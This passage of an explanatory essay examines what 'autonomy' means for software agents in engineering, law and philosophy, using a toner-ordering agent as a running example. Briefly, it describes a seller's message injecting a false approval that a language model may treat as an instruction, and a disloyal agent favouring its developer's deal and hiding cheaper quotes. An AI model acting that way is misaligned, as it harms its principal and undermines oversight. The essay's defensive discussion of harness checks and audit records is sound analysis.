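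The agent also needs a criterion for deciding how to use its control, but the derivation does not require this criterion to be a goal. A rule such as "Order ten cartridges when fewer than three are left" is enough, even if the program contains no description of a well-supplied office.

The toner agent failed Castelfranchi's test partly because the firm can change the agent's goals by typing a new instruction. Omicini's definition is easier to satisfy, because the new instruction reaches the agent as data and the agent's own code determines what happens next.

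### The case for building systems this way

A component that starts itself and can refuse requests is harder to rely on than one that always carries them out, so engineers need a good reason to build it. Jennings (2000), in *On agent-based software engineering*, argued that the reason is complexity. A complex system consists of almost independent subsystems. Interactions within a subsystem are typically at least ten times as frequent as interactions between subsystems, and more predictable. Engineers can foresee many of the interactions between subsystems, but some will happen at unexpected times and for unexpected reasons. Jennings concluded that components should decide at run time which other components to interact with, and about what.

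His main example is a factory that makes goods to order, such as cars built to each customer's specification. The standard method is to draw up a schedule for the whole factory, usually for a day at a time. Machines break down and operations overrun, so the factory rarely keeps to it. The controller must then either draw up a new schedule or use the old one as a rough guide.

In the agent-based version, every part and every machine has an agent. A part's agent tries to get the part to the end of the line with all necessary operations done. A machine's agent tries to process as much as possible and decides which parts to accept and in what order. The two negotiate over each operation. If a machine fails, the part's agent tries another one. If one component of a car is late, the agents for the other components agree on a new time to meet it.

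In ADTmag, Odell described a similar system that General Motors used for painting vehicles. Each paint booth bid for the next vehicle on a shared list. A booth that was already spraying the right colour bid more than one that would have to change colours. If a booth broke down, the others took over its work.

Jennings claimed that such systems have higher throughput and greater resilience, but gave no figures. He admitted that no quantitative data showed agent-based methods to be better than other ways of building software, and that they make a system's behaviour harder to predict. Parunak argued in their favour that if 100 agents have ten behaviours each, programmers need to write only 1,000 behaviours, but the agents can combine them in 10<sup>100</sup> ways. However, engineers could test only a tiny fraction of those combinations.

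The factory example supports local decisions more strongly than it supports a right to refuse. All the agents belong to one company, and a machine's agent turns a part away based on its own queue. A central scheduler with up-to-date information and enough computing power might do the job equally well. The case for a right to refuse is stronger when the components belong to different firms, as they do when the toner agent deals with sellers, because no central scheduler would have authority over all of them.

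### Who can write the agent's inputs

Nowostawski and Purvis's test depends on an agent's inputs, not on its ability to refuse. They stated it for Turing machines, but it is simpler in set notation. Let *R* be the set of data sources that agent A reads in a given context, and let *W*(B) be the set of sources that agent B can write to.

- B controls A if *R* ⊆ *W*(B), so that B can write everything A reads.
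- A is relatively autonomous if no single agent B can do this.
- A is absolutely autonomous if *R* ⊄ *W*(B₁) ∪ *W*(B₂) ∪ …, so that even all the agents in the system together cannot write everything A reads.

Suppose that when the toner agent chooses a seller, it reads

*R* = {instructions, stock count, quote 1, quote 2}.

The firm writes the instructions and the stock count, and each of two sellers writes its own quote. No single party can write all four, so the agent is relatively autonomous. It is not absolutely autonomous, because the firm and the sellers together can. If the firm first tests the agent with invented quotes, it writes the whole of *R* during the test and so controls the agent, even though the program is the same.

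This test and encapsulated control can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a program is autonomous. In the trial, the firm controls the agent by Nowostawski and Purvis's definition, but the agent can still refuse an over-budget order. The spreadsheet that pulls in a bank's exchange rates passes their test, even though it recalculates whenever its user tells it to. The test also gives every source the same weight. If the firm instructs the agent to buy only from the first seller, the agent still counts as relatively autonomous as long as it keeps reading the quotes.

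Nowostawski and Purvis claimed that absolute autonomy makes no sense for computation. They treated an agent as a function from the data it reads to the data it writes, so it cannot do anything independently of its inputs. They had also built a system in which programs evolve, and concluded that the programs would keep becoming more complex only with a constant supply of outside information. A closed group of agents would be limited in what it could learn.

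That is a reasonable argument against complete freedom from outside influence, but their formula for absolute autonomy requires something different, namely an input that no agent in the system can write. If the toner agent started reading a weather forecast from outside the system to anticipate late deliveries, the formula would make it absolutely autonomous, even though their argument is that outside influence rules out absolute autonomy. They partly recognise this when they say that the concept is meaningful in open systems, where some data come from beyond the agents.

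### Assuming that others are autonomous

Nowostawski and Purvis still considered absolute autonomy a useful assumption. Weigand and Dignum (2004) had already suggested, in *I am autonomous, you are autonomous*, that researchers stop looking for the part of an agent that makes it autonomous. They argued that in electronic commerce and many other practical settings, it is reasonable to assume that agents are autonomous and to ask how to cope with that.

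This suits the toner agent's situation. The firm cannot inspect a seller's code, and the seller's agent might have motivations of its own, follow three fixed rules or be a person typing replies. The firm's engineers do not need to know which, as long as their buying agent still works if the seller's agent ignores a request, declines it or offers something different.

Nowostawski and Purvis built this assumption into a software platform called KEA. When an ordinary program calls a function in a shared library, the library cannot refuse, and the link between them usually lasts until the program ends. In KEA, an agent looks for a partner only when it needs one. The partner may decline, and the caller must then find another. If it accepts, the link lasts for one task, and the caller must ask again next time.

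An older method, the Contract Net Protocol, relies on the same idea. As Jennings and colleagues describe it, an agent with a task announces it, other agents bid, and the first agent awards the task to the best bidder. A busy agent does not have to bid. The toner agent could announce that it needs ten cartridges without knowing in advance which sellers would respond.

### Systems that run themselves by policy

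Other engineers wanted software that was autonomous from its operators, whatever its relations with other components. In 2001 IBM launched a research programme called autonomic computing, named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and breathing without conscious effort. Large computer systems were becoming too complicated for administrators to tune by hand, so IBM proposed that the systems configure, repair, optimise and protect themselves.

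An administrator would write a policy, such as requiring a website to respond within two seconds. A managing program would then monitor the servers, analyse any problem, plan a change and carry it out, perhaps by moving a spare server to the busy site. *Autonomous software* (2005) gives the same reason for wanting such systems and describes them as taking over the choice of actions from users and operators.

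The two senses of autonomy differ in who Y is in Carabelea and colleagues' definition. For Odell and Omicini, Y is any other component that might try to make this one run. In autonomic computing, Y is the administrator, who sets the policy but lets the managing program choose how to carry it out. That program could obey every call from other software and still be autonomous in this second sense.

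### Workflows and language-model agents

Engineers who work with language models usually make a different distinction. Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents* contrasts workflows, which follow code paths that programmers wrote in advance, with agents, which direct their own process and adapt it to feedback. Spring AI's *Building Effective Agents*, part of the documentation for a Java toolkit, adopts the same distinction. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* identifies the difference as the loop that the harness runs.

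A toner workflow might read the stock count, have a model write a request for quotes and pick the best reply, and then buy the toner. The model performs two of the steps, but the steps always run in the same order. A toner agent would have tools for the same tasks and could use them in any order. If both quotes were high, it might look for a third seller or check whether the office could wait a week.

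The distinction between workflows and agents is closer to the Defense Science Board's distinction between automated and autonomous systems than to Odell's distinction between objects and agents. A workflow that starts itself every morning and rejects orders over budget has encapsulated control and would be an autonomous agent under Omicini's definition, but it can't choose its path while it is running.

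Many deployed agents are close to that line. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 20 development teams and a survey of 306 practitioners, concentrating on 86 systems in use or in pilot trials. It found that 68% of the deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams deliberately gave up some capability to keep their agents controllable. About 93% of the agents served people rather than other software, so most probably had little need yet for Weigand and Dignum's assumption. The fieldwork ended in November 2025, and the respondents came largely through the researchers' professional networks, so the figures may understate how much freedom agents have now.

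Language-model agents also fit awkwardly into Odell's table. The model alone resembles a subroutine, because it runs when the harness calls it, using instructions and history that the harness supplies each time. The harness runs the continuous loop but depends on the model to choose the next step. Only the two together have encapsulated control, and even then the agent's behaviour depends on a model that usually belongs to another company. Of the 20 teams Pan and colleagues studied, 17 used closed models from outside suppliers. Some teams kept old models running because newer ones broke their agents.

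An agent's state may not be private either. *Agentic Software* (2026) quotes a definition of "agentic engineering" from LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, in which agents work as a team with defined roles and shared memory. Sharing memory helps agents cooperate, but it removes some of the protection that objects introduced, because one agent can change what another remembers. Multi-agent systems already shared data this way in the 1980s, using "blackboards", data structures on which agents left messages for one another. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) criticizes current work for overlooking decades of such research, including existing communication standards and negotiation methods.

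The biggest change is in how an agent refuses. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) notes that traditional agents ran on explicitly programmed beliefs, goals and plans, so an engineer could find the rule for refusing an order and check it. A language model's refusals come from its training and its prompt. The firm's instructions and a seller's messages both reach the model as text, and the model may treat a seller's message such as "the manager has approved 50 cartridges" as if it came from the firm. Omicini's principle that only data crosses the boundary still holds, but it offers much less protection when the model can treat data as instructions. Engineers can restore some of that protection by putting the most important refusals in the harness. If ordinary code checks the $2,000 limit before every payment, a payment over the limit will not go through even if a seller persuades the model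 to attempt it.

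## The view from law: authority to act for someone else

Suppose the toner agent needs ten cartridges at $80 each and enters 10 in a seller's order form, but the seller counts in packs of ten. The harness checks payments but not orders on credit, so 100 cartridges arrive with a bill for $8,000. The firm objects that it had set a $2,000 limit and that the program acted on its own. A lawyer would first ask whether the order counts as the firm's act, and would consider how independently the program worked only later, if at all. The order may well count as the firm's act, even though nobody at the firm saw it or wanted it.

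The law has long dealt with people who act for others while making their own decisions. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US agency law, notes in a comment that a principal's control is never complete, because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands". Agency law therefore focuses on when an agent's act binds the principal and what the agent owes the principal.

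### Authority and loyalty

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) starts from the Restatement's definition of agency. Agency arises when one person (the principal) agrees that another (the agent) will act on their behalf and under their control, and the agent agrees to do so. The relationship is fiduciary, which means the agent must put the principal's interests first.

An agent has actual authority to do whatever they reasonably believe the principal wants done, including things the principal never mentioned. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of a manager who, at 3 p.m., hands an assistant a document that has to reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day. The manager gets on the phone before the assistant can ask questions. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, although others charge $100 and $75. The assistant probably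 has authority to do so, because the job is urgent and the manager set no limit. If the manager had set a limit of $100, the assistant might have to pay the extra $50.

Apparent authority depends on what the third party can see. Suppose a firm gives an employee the title of purchasing manager and privately tells them to spend no more than $2,000. The employee orders $8,000 worth of toner. If purchasing managers normally place orders of that size, a seller who knows the title but not the limit can hold the firm to the order. The employee had no actual authority to place it, but the firm created the seller's belief by giving the employee the title. The belief has to come from something the principal did, so an agent cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

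Desai and Riedl point out that without such a rule, principals could keep the good bargains their agents made and disown the bad ones, and nobody would want to deal with an agent. Third parties also need to know whose credit they are relying on. If an agent does not reveal that it is acting for a principal, or does not name the principal, the agent normally becomes a party to the contract and can be sued on it.

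The agent owes the principal duties in return for the power to bind them. The duty of obedience requires the agent to stay within their actual authority and follow lawful instructions. An agent also generally needs the principal's consent to appoint a subagent, except in an emergency when the principal is out of reach. The duty of loyalty forbids an agent to profit from the position, help the other side, compete with the principal or misuse confidential information. Suppose a principal sends an agent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000 and the agent finds them for $9,000. An agent who charged the principal $10,000 and kept the difference would stay within the spending limit but breach the duty of loyalty. Because of this duty, the principal does not have to foresee and prohibit every possible abuse.

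### Why a program cannot be an agent in law

According to the Restatement, a computer program cannot be a principal or an agent, because both must be persons. A person in this sense is an individual, an organisation, a government body or some other entity with the legal capacity to hold rights and incur obligations. This test does not depend on intelligence or skill, so even a program that does an employee's job perfectly cannot be an agent unless lawmakers or courts give it legal capacity.

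Desai and Riedl add that software cannot consent to the relationship, and that the penalties that discipline human agents do not work on it. A human agent who exceeds their authority may lose pay, owe damages or even face criminal charges. These penalties would not deter the toner agent, which has no money or career to lose.

The Restatement's comment says that programs are instruments of their users "at present", so the classification could change. Kolt notes that the comment cites only one article in support and omits earlier scholars who disagreed. Some critics argue that agency law already expects agents to use discretion and sometimes to depart from their instructions, so autonomous programs should fit it well. They are right that a program's independence doesn't rule it out as an agent, but it would still lack legal capacity. Lawyers therefore need some other reason to hold the firm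 to the toner agent's order.

### The program as a tool

The simplest reason is that the program is the firm's tool, so whatever it does is the firm's doing. The strongest support for this view comes from machines that have sold things unattended for generations. Dahiyat (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Law*, cites a 1933 US decision that a vending machine could conclude a sale unsupervised. The machine had no capacity to make contracts but did not need it, because the buyer and the owner had it.

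This view also makes it hard to escape responsibility by blaming the software. For example, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity.

Dahiyat thinks the view works less well for more sophisticated programs. The owner of a vending machine knows, or ought to know, what it will sell and for how much. The user of a software agent may not know that a contract exists, let alone its terms, so treating those terms as the user's own offer is a fiction. Dahiyat proposes a "gradual approach", with one standard of responsibility for software that acts automatically while someone attends to it and another for software that acts autonomously and unattended. But the seller's rights could then depend on how closely the buyer was watching the software, which the seller usually cannot tell.

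### Electronic agents

Legislators dealt with the fiction by not requiring anyone to know about the contract. The US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to messages without review by an individual. Under section 14, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the resulting terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person.

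Despite the name, an electronic agent needs no authority and owes no loyalty. UETA's official comments call it a tool and treat its acts as those of the person who uses it. They anticipate programs that might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", but leave it to the courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. Under UETA, a person cannot avoid a contract made by a program by arguing that nobody knew about it. Ordinary contract law still determines the terms and the effect of any mistake.

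The *Model Law on Automated Contracting* (UNCITRAL, 2025) deals with surprises more directly. UNCITRAL, the United Nations body that drafts model commercial laws for countries to adopt, completed it in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators. The Model Law covers any computer system that can act without needing human review or intervention, whether or not the system is deterministic. Both a Kasbah agent and a language-model agent would therefore qualify. A UNCITRAL draft of the guide described some AI systems as operating "autonomously", a word it put in quotation marks. The corresponding passage in the final version refers instead to "varying degrees of human intervention".

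Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whose act an automated action is. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person cannot disown it solely because the outcome was unexpected. Article 8 then gives the user a limited way out, unless the parties have agreed otherwise. The other party may not rely on the action if two conditions hold:

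- The user could not reasonably have expected the action.
- The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it.

Under Article 7, the $8,000 order is the firm's, however surprising. A new seller could probably enforce it, since it would have no reason to think that 100 cartridges was a mistake. A seller that had supplied ten cartridges a month for years should have been suspicious, so the second condition might hold.

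The firm could still fail on the first condition. It probably did not expect this particular order, but it might well have expected a language model to misread an order form from time to time. The wording refers only to "the action", so courts could ask about either the specific order or the general kind of mistake. If they ask about the specific order, Article 8 will protect users much more often than if they ask about the general kind of mistake, which would leave users least protected against the best-known faults.

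Countries can leave Article 8 out when they adopt the Model Law, and businesses can replace it by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a working draft of standard terms for automated contracts between businesses. The European Law Institute had not approved the May 2026 draft.

### Programs with beliefs and intentions

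The test in Article 8 is what the people on each side expected. In *Cognitive automata and the law* (*Artificial Intelligence and Law*, 2009), Sartor argued that courts should also consider what the program believed and intended. Many legal rules depend on somebody's state of mind. For example, a contract may be voidable because one side deceived the other or noticed the other's mistake. If no human reviewed the contract, no human had beliefs about its terms, so courts must either ignore states of mind or use the program's.

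Sartor's main example is an online jewellery shop. A software agent sets prices using a database in which an expert has wrongly listed a gold ring as gold-plated silver. It offers the ring for €20, and a buyer accepts. The photograph of the ring clearly shows the words "solid gold 18 K". If a human shopkeeper had made this mistake and the buyer could have recognised it, the shop could normally cancel the sale. If courts looked only at the messages, they would find a valid offer and a valid acceptance, and the buyer would keep the ring. Sartor considers this absurd and argues that the shop should be able to cancel, because the agent believed the ring was silver and the buyer could recognise the mistake.

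Sartor's idea of a belief comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. We can use the laws of physics, as with a falling stone. We can assume that it will work as its designer intended, as with a lighter. Or we can assume that it has beliefs and goals and will act sensibly on them, which Dennett called the intentional stance. For a complicated software agent, the intentional stance is often the only practical choice. A court that adopts it can infer the agent's intentions from its behaviour, as courts already do with people, without deciding whether the agent is conscious.

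Sartor also better explains why the contract binds the user. The user did not want this particular contract, and may not have been able to foresee it, but did choose to let the program decide. The program has no rights or duties of its own, so the contract's effects fall on the user. Sartor compares this to using a human representative, but accepts that some rules about human agents don't carry over.

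The approach works particularly well for deceit. Suppose a seller falsely tells the toner agent that the manager has approved 50 cartridges, and the agent orders them. If the agent is only a tool, it is hard to say whom the seller deceived, since no human at the firm read the message. On Sartor's view, the seller deceived the agent, and the firm should be able to cancel the order as if the seller had deceived an employee.

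But it may be difficult to prove what a program believed. In the ring example, the database contains the false description. A language model may have no comparable record, and Kolt notes that finding out what such models "know" is still an open scientific question. This matters more when the user wants to cancel the contract because of a mistake than when the other side only has to show that it reasonably relied on what the program told it. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about mistaken cryptocurrency trades, the courts looked to the programmer's state of mind rather than the program's.

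Article 8 might also stop the buyer from keeping the ring, but only if the shop could not reasonably have expected the sale. An expert's occasional mistake in a large database is fairly easy to expect. Sartor's approach would protect the shop anyway, because the agent made a mistake that the buyer could recognise.

### The program as a legal person

The most ambitious proposal is to give software agents legal personality. Samir Chopra and Laurence White discussed it in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), but also defended the more modest idea of applying the rules of agency to programs without making them persons. The firm would then have to honour an order only if the toner agent had actual or apparent authority to place it. There is a precedent in Roman law, where slaves were not legal persons but could make some contracts that bound their masters.

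Chopra and White thought that the case for using agency law grows stronger as programs become more autonomous. According to Desai and Riedl, they concluded that the law would eventually have to accept programs as persons. Companies are already legal persons, though they have neither minds nor bodies. In Casanovas and Noriega's summary of the practical argument, it may be hard to say who should pay when a program causes harm through a decision no human made. If the program were a legal person, victims would have a single party to sue, just as they can sue a company instead of its shareholders. The program's status could be limited to duties and liability, without fundamental rights.

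In February 2017, the European Parliament passed a resolution on robotics that asked the European Commission to consider, in the long run, making at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission never proposed such a law. In October 2020, Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality, since the harm they cause nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with them.

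Sartor had already explained that a software agent with legal personality would need money of its own, so its user would have to set up a fund for it. If creditors could claim only the fund, the user would be safe from larger losses. If the firm put $2,000 into the toner agent's fund, the seller would recover at most $2,000 of its $8,000, so personality would move most of the loss from the firm to the seller. The firm could also empty the fund before the seller sued. Even identifying the debtor could be difficult, because programs can be copied, split up or deleted.

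A firm that wants limited liability can instead set up a company that uses the software agent to trade. The seller can then sue the company at a known address, under rules that already deal with insolvency and fraud. I think electronic personality would add little for agents that work for someone. The argument for it is stronger when a program keeps running after its owner has died or disappeared, but even then it would help victims only if the program still had money.

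### Agency law as a guide to design

A program cannot legally be an agent, but agency law may still help people design and regulate software agents. Kolt uses it as an "analytic lens", and Desai and Riedl also apply it only by analogy. Their earlier paper, *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025), identified two problems that computer scientists had neglected. One is loyalty. Suppose a user wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the $450 one because the agent's developer has a deal with that seller. The purchase is within the user's limit, and the user may never learn about the cheaper offer. The other problem is disclosure, since a seller needs to know whom the agent is buying for.

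Kolt also considers loyalty essential, but doubts that the usual ways of controlling agents will work on software. A bonus does not motivate a program, and although developers could design programs to seek money, this would create the very conflicts of interest that agency law tries to prevent. Monitoring is difficult when agents work faster than people can follow, and it is unclear how anyone could punish them. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities more visible, divide liability among those who build and use the agents, and make agents serve society's interests as well as their users'.

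Desai and Riedl reply that software needs software controls, many of which already exist. An agent can buy something only if the seller's system accepts the order, and online marketplaces already verify payments and handle disputes. Desai and Riedl also criticise Kolt for concentrating on harm to principals and overlooking the third parties who make contracts with agents. Kolt does discuss harm to outsiders, but says much less about what a seller needs to know before accepting an order.

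Existing controls seem to work best for obedience and disclosure. Ordinary code can enforce a $2,000 limit, and a signed mandate like AP2's can show a merchant what the user approved. Loyalty is harder to enforce, because the $425 and $450 purchases would both pass these checks. Desai and Riedl want developers to train models to be loyal, alongside the usual aims of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They also think developers can require software to report information to its principal "with little room to disobey". Kolt is less confident, citing research in which models deceived people and strategically withheld information.

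Kolt suggests that the law could presume an agent was disloyal unless it could show how its actions served the user. This would help with the toner agent. The firm could then require a record of every quote the agent received and an explanation for any choice that wasn't the cheapest. The harness should keep this record, since a disloyal agent might leave out the cheaper quotes.

### Does the word autonomy do any legal work?

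None of these rules depends on a precise measure of autonomy, but the EU's AI Act of 2024 includes the word in its definition of an AI system. An AI system must be machine-based, be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and infer from its inputs how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. In the preamble, autonomy means some degree of independence from human involvement.

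The phrase requires very little autonomy. A Kasbah agent would meet the requirement because it negotiates without its user, but it would probably still fall outside the Act because it follows rules that people wrote and does not infer anything in the relevant sense. A language-model agent meets both the autonomy and inference requirements, whether it asks for approval before every purchase or none. If legislators deleted the words about autonomy, the inference requirement would probably still exclude nearly all the same programs.

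The degree of autonomy matters more elsewhere in the Act. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems to match their risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The Commission also considers autonomy, among other factors, when it decides whether to add uses to the high-risk list. These provisions can affect a developer's duties, but they do not determine whether the firm must pay for its toner. The Act's definition closely follows one from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which deliberately left responsibility and liability to individual jurisdictions.

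Casanovas and Noriega argue that no dictionary-style definition could capture legal autonomy, because the term gets its meaning from a network of related concepts, including agency, delegation, governance, harm and liability. They compiled the network's definitions partly by prompting Google's Gemini model and checking the results against their own knowledge, so the individual definitions are weak evidence of what the law is. Their broader claim is more persuasive, because earlier legal scholars had already used autonomy to mean discretion in certain matters, independence, decentralisation, or exclusive powers to govern, and these have quite different consequences.

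In the toner order, for example, a court could not decide who has to pay just from the fact that the agent chose the quantity autonomously. It would also need to know who was using the agent, what the seller could reasonably have believed and which rules on mistake apply. Two firms could run identical programs with identical latitude and still get different results if only one firm's seller knew about the $2,000 limit.

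## The philosophical objection: autonomy belongs to persons

Philosophers who object to calling the toner agent autonomous think that an autonomous being decides for itself what to aim at, and that only persons do that. They can accept everything engineers and lawyers report about the agent, including that it works for weeks without help, corrects its estimates, turns down some requests and can commit the firm to a purchase, but they deny that any of this amounts to autonomy.

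### Giving oneself a law

The objection goes back to Immanuel Kant, who in 1785 defined autonomy of the will as "the property of the will by which it is a law to itself". Chiodo (2021) asks in *Human autonomy, technological automation (and reverse)* how a word Kant chose for something essentially human came to describe cars.

Kant held that the rules people give themselves must pass a test, which is whether they could consistently want everyone to follow the same rule. A buyer with no money who falsely promises to pay a seller next month fails this test, because if everyone made false promises when short of cash, nobody would believe them. A buyer who stays honest because the rule fails the test obeys a law of their own reason. One who stays honest from fear of a lawsuit, or on an employer's orders, obeys something outside the will, which Kant called heteronomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia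 of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains that even a person's own desires cannot supply the content of this law. Any honesty the toner agent shows sellers comes from its training and instructions, so Kant would call it heteronomous however well it behaved.

Moving by itself would not make the agent autonomous either. Kant imagined a being driven by thoughts instead of gears and called it a spiritual automaton. If human freedom were no more than this, he wrote, it would be no better than the freedom of a turnspit, a device that turns roasting meat by itself once wound up. A Kantian could say the same of encapsulated control, because somebody else wrote the rules the agent follows, even though no other component starts it.

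### Reflecting on one's motives

Most choices, such as which printer to buy, have little to do with universal moral law. Philosophers therefore distinguish moral autonomy from personal autonomy, which people can have in any part of their lives. Gerald Dworkin gave one of the best-known accounts of personal autonomy. In his original version, people are autonomous if they reflect on their motives and identify with them. For example, a smoker who is happy to be one identifies with the desire for a cigarette, while a smoker who wishes the craving would go away does not.

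To "identify" with a desire might mean admitting that it is one's own, but the reluctant smoker can do that too. It might instead mean approving of the desire, but people have many traits, such as impatience, that are fully theirs even though they disapprove of them. Partly because of such objections, Dworkin dropped the requirement, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*. In his revised account, people need the capacity to ask whether they identify with their desires, whatever the answer.

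Dworkin also treated autonomy as a feature of a person, not of particular acts. A patient can remain an autonomous person while following a doctor's orders for a week. Under Carabelea and colleagues' definition, by contrast, an agent can be autonomous about the choice of seller but not about the budget.

### The argument

Kant and Dworkin disagree about a lot, but their followers can make the same simple argument against calling software autonomous. In this argument, an "end" is something an agent aims at.

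1. An agent is autonomous only if it is the author of its ends.
2. Other people assign a software agent's ends or train them into it.
3. Therefore, a software agent is not autonomous.

If the argument works, it counts against all three technical and legal meanings. An agent that runs unattended and learns to order ten cartridges instead of seven has become better at serving a goal the firm chose. A component that refuses an order over budget is enforcing a budget someone else set. The agent's order binds the firm because the law treats it as the firm's own act, which suggests the firm is its author.

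Tollon's *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?* discusses a similar argument by Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman. They accept that machines can be autonomous in the engineers' sense, but they reserve moral autonomy for people, who can claim authorship of the reasons they act on. They argue that a machine's reasons always trace back to its designers and users. A traffic light and a traffic officer may do the same job at a junction, but Johnson and Noorman deny that the two are morally the same.

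### Programs that generate goals

The second premise fits the toner agent, whose goal was typed in by the firm. It fits less well the agents that Luck and colleagues designed, which generate goals from motivations. Nobody tells such an agent to order an express delivery, but a defender of the premise can reply that a programmer still chose its motivations.

In *The emergence of artificial autonomy*, Cardoso and Pereira simulated populations playing the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating but both do worse if both cheat. Some players could recognise others' intentions, make commitments or accept apologies. Successful strategies spread from one generation to the next, and these abilities made cooperation more likely to emerge and last. Cardoso and Pereira conclude that autonomy comes in degrees, can emerge in artificial systems, and should be separated from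 freedom, which Kant equated with it. Their simulations show that stable norms can arise without being programmed directly. But the researchers chose the payoffs and gave the players their abilities, so the defender can make the same reply as before.

Language models are a harder case, because training can leave them with tendencies that nobody intended, and Johnson and Noorman cannot trace these back to a designer's intention. But if such a tendency is an accident of training, it has no author, not even the model. Chiodo points out that the Greek verb behind "automation" meant to act of oneself, but also to act offhand or at random, and that Automatia was a goddess of chance. "Automation" therefore describes an accidental tendency better than "autonomy" does. The second premise still holds if we broaden it to say that a software agent's ends come from people or from accidents of training.

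### Ends that come from upbringing

The step from the premises to the conclusion is weaker. People also get their ends from elsewhere, including their parents, culture and genes. If getting ends from elsewhere ruled out being their author, nobody would be autonomous, and autonomy could not distinguish persons from programs. List (2024) argues similarly in *Can AI systems have free will?* that if free will required control over everything that shaped one's personality, nobody could have it. Judges do not require such control when they hold somebody to a contract.

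Authorship must therefore depend on what people do with their ends once they have them. *Autonomy, ethical* (Reath 1998) describes two approaches. The first allows autonomous people to hold any values, as long as they accept them on their own. The second also requires that they be able to revise values that fall short of some objective standard. Someone whose parents raised them to be thrifty could be autonomous on either approach. But the argument's second premise is only about where ends come from, so the argument needs a different one, that software agents cannot reflect on their ends and then accept or change them.

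That is less obvious than the original premise. A language model can write a thoughtful page on whether buying toner is worthwhile, and it may refuse a task it judges harmful. Under Dworkin's revised account, raising the question might seem to be enough for autonomy. A critic could answer that the model is only producing text, or that its standards for judging ends also came from training. The second answer is a problem for people too, since their standards also came from somewhere. If a desire is authentic only when a higher-order judgement endorses it, that judgement needs endorsement in turn, and so on without end. Some philosophers try to stop the regress by adding conditions on how the reflection came about, such as freedom from manipulation.

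The objection is strongest when it relies on manipulation. Parents influence a child, but they cannot specify what the child will want as an adult, and by then they mostly have to use persuasion. The firm can change the toner agent's goal with one line of text, and the model's developer can retrain it until its reflections reach the conclusions the developer wants. If somebody could do this to a person, we would doubt that the person's choices were their own. This is a good reason to deny that the toner agent has personal autonomy, but it depends on others' control over the agent, not on its being software, so it would not apply to a program that could revise its own goals and that nobody could overwrite. Tollon expects machines to set their own goals and update their own programming, but offers this only as an intuition.

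Some philosophers doubt that reflection matters so much. *I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk 2024) contrasts the usual view with enactivism, which explains cognition through a system's activity in its environment. For enactivists, an autonomous agent is a distinct individual that starts its own activity and regulates it by its own norms. A bacterium that swims towards glucose has at least minimal autonomy, because the glucose helps it survive. A tremor caused by Parkinson's disease starts inside the patient but is not the patient's action, because it serves no such norm. The toner agent would fail this test, because running out of toner is bad for the firm but does not affect the agent's survival. Enactivists therefore exclude it without limiting autonomy to persons, and Tomczyk thinks that an artificial system could in principle qualify without being biologically alive.

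### Autonomy without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, reject the requirement that an agent have a mind. They define autonomy as the ability to change state without a stimulus, relative to a "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer chooses to describe. An agent must also respond to stimuli and be able to change the rules by which its state changes.

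Suppose the toner agent asks for quotes at 8 a.m. on Monday. An office manager who observes only its messages and orders sees it act without being contacted, so at that level it is autonomous. An engineer who also observes the harness sees a timer send the agent a signal first, so it is equally correct to say that, at the engineer's level, the agent is responding to a stimulus.

Floridi and Sanders treat morality similarly. An observer picks some features and sets a threshold, and an agent is morally good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. If the threshold were zero false statements to sellers, the toner agent would be evil at that level if it lied about a rival's quote, but it would not necessarily be responsible for the lie. They separate being good or evil from being responsible so that programs, animals and organisations can be moral agents without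 free will or mental states.

A Kantian could complain that this changes the subject, and that an observer can make almost anything count as autonomous by leaving out enough detail. Even the turnspit changes state without a stimulus if the description omits its spring. A defender could answer that some levels suit a purpose better than others. A cook who wants to know why the meat has stopped turning needs a description that includes the spring. This answer is reasonable, but it limits what Floridi and Sanders can say against Kant. The manager's level may suit a seller who wants to predict the agent's next message, but it leaves out who set the agent's ends, which is what the Kantian wants to know.

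### Autonomy as the absence of a mandate

*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also rejects the word "autonomous" for machines commonly described that way, but for a different reason. It defines an agent as autonomous when no one still holds a mandate over it, written *J<sub>t</sub>* = ∅, where *J<sub>t</sub>* is the mandate at time *t*. A self-driving car is therefore delegated rather than autonomous if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

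The paper classes a program that learns a game by playing against itself as autonomous, even if somebody built in the goal of winning and its owner can switch it off, because neither fact amounts to a mandate over the program. Kant would call the same program heteronomous. A human purchasing manager would be the opposite case. The firm can revoke the manager's authority, so the paper's test would make the manager a delegated agent at work, but Dworkin could still call the manager an autonomous person, because the manager can ask whether the job is worth doing.

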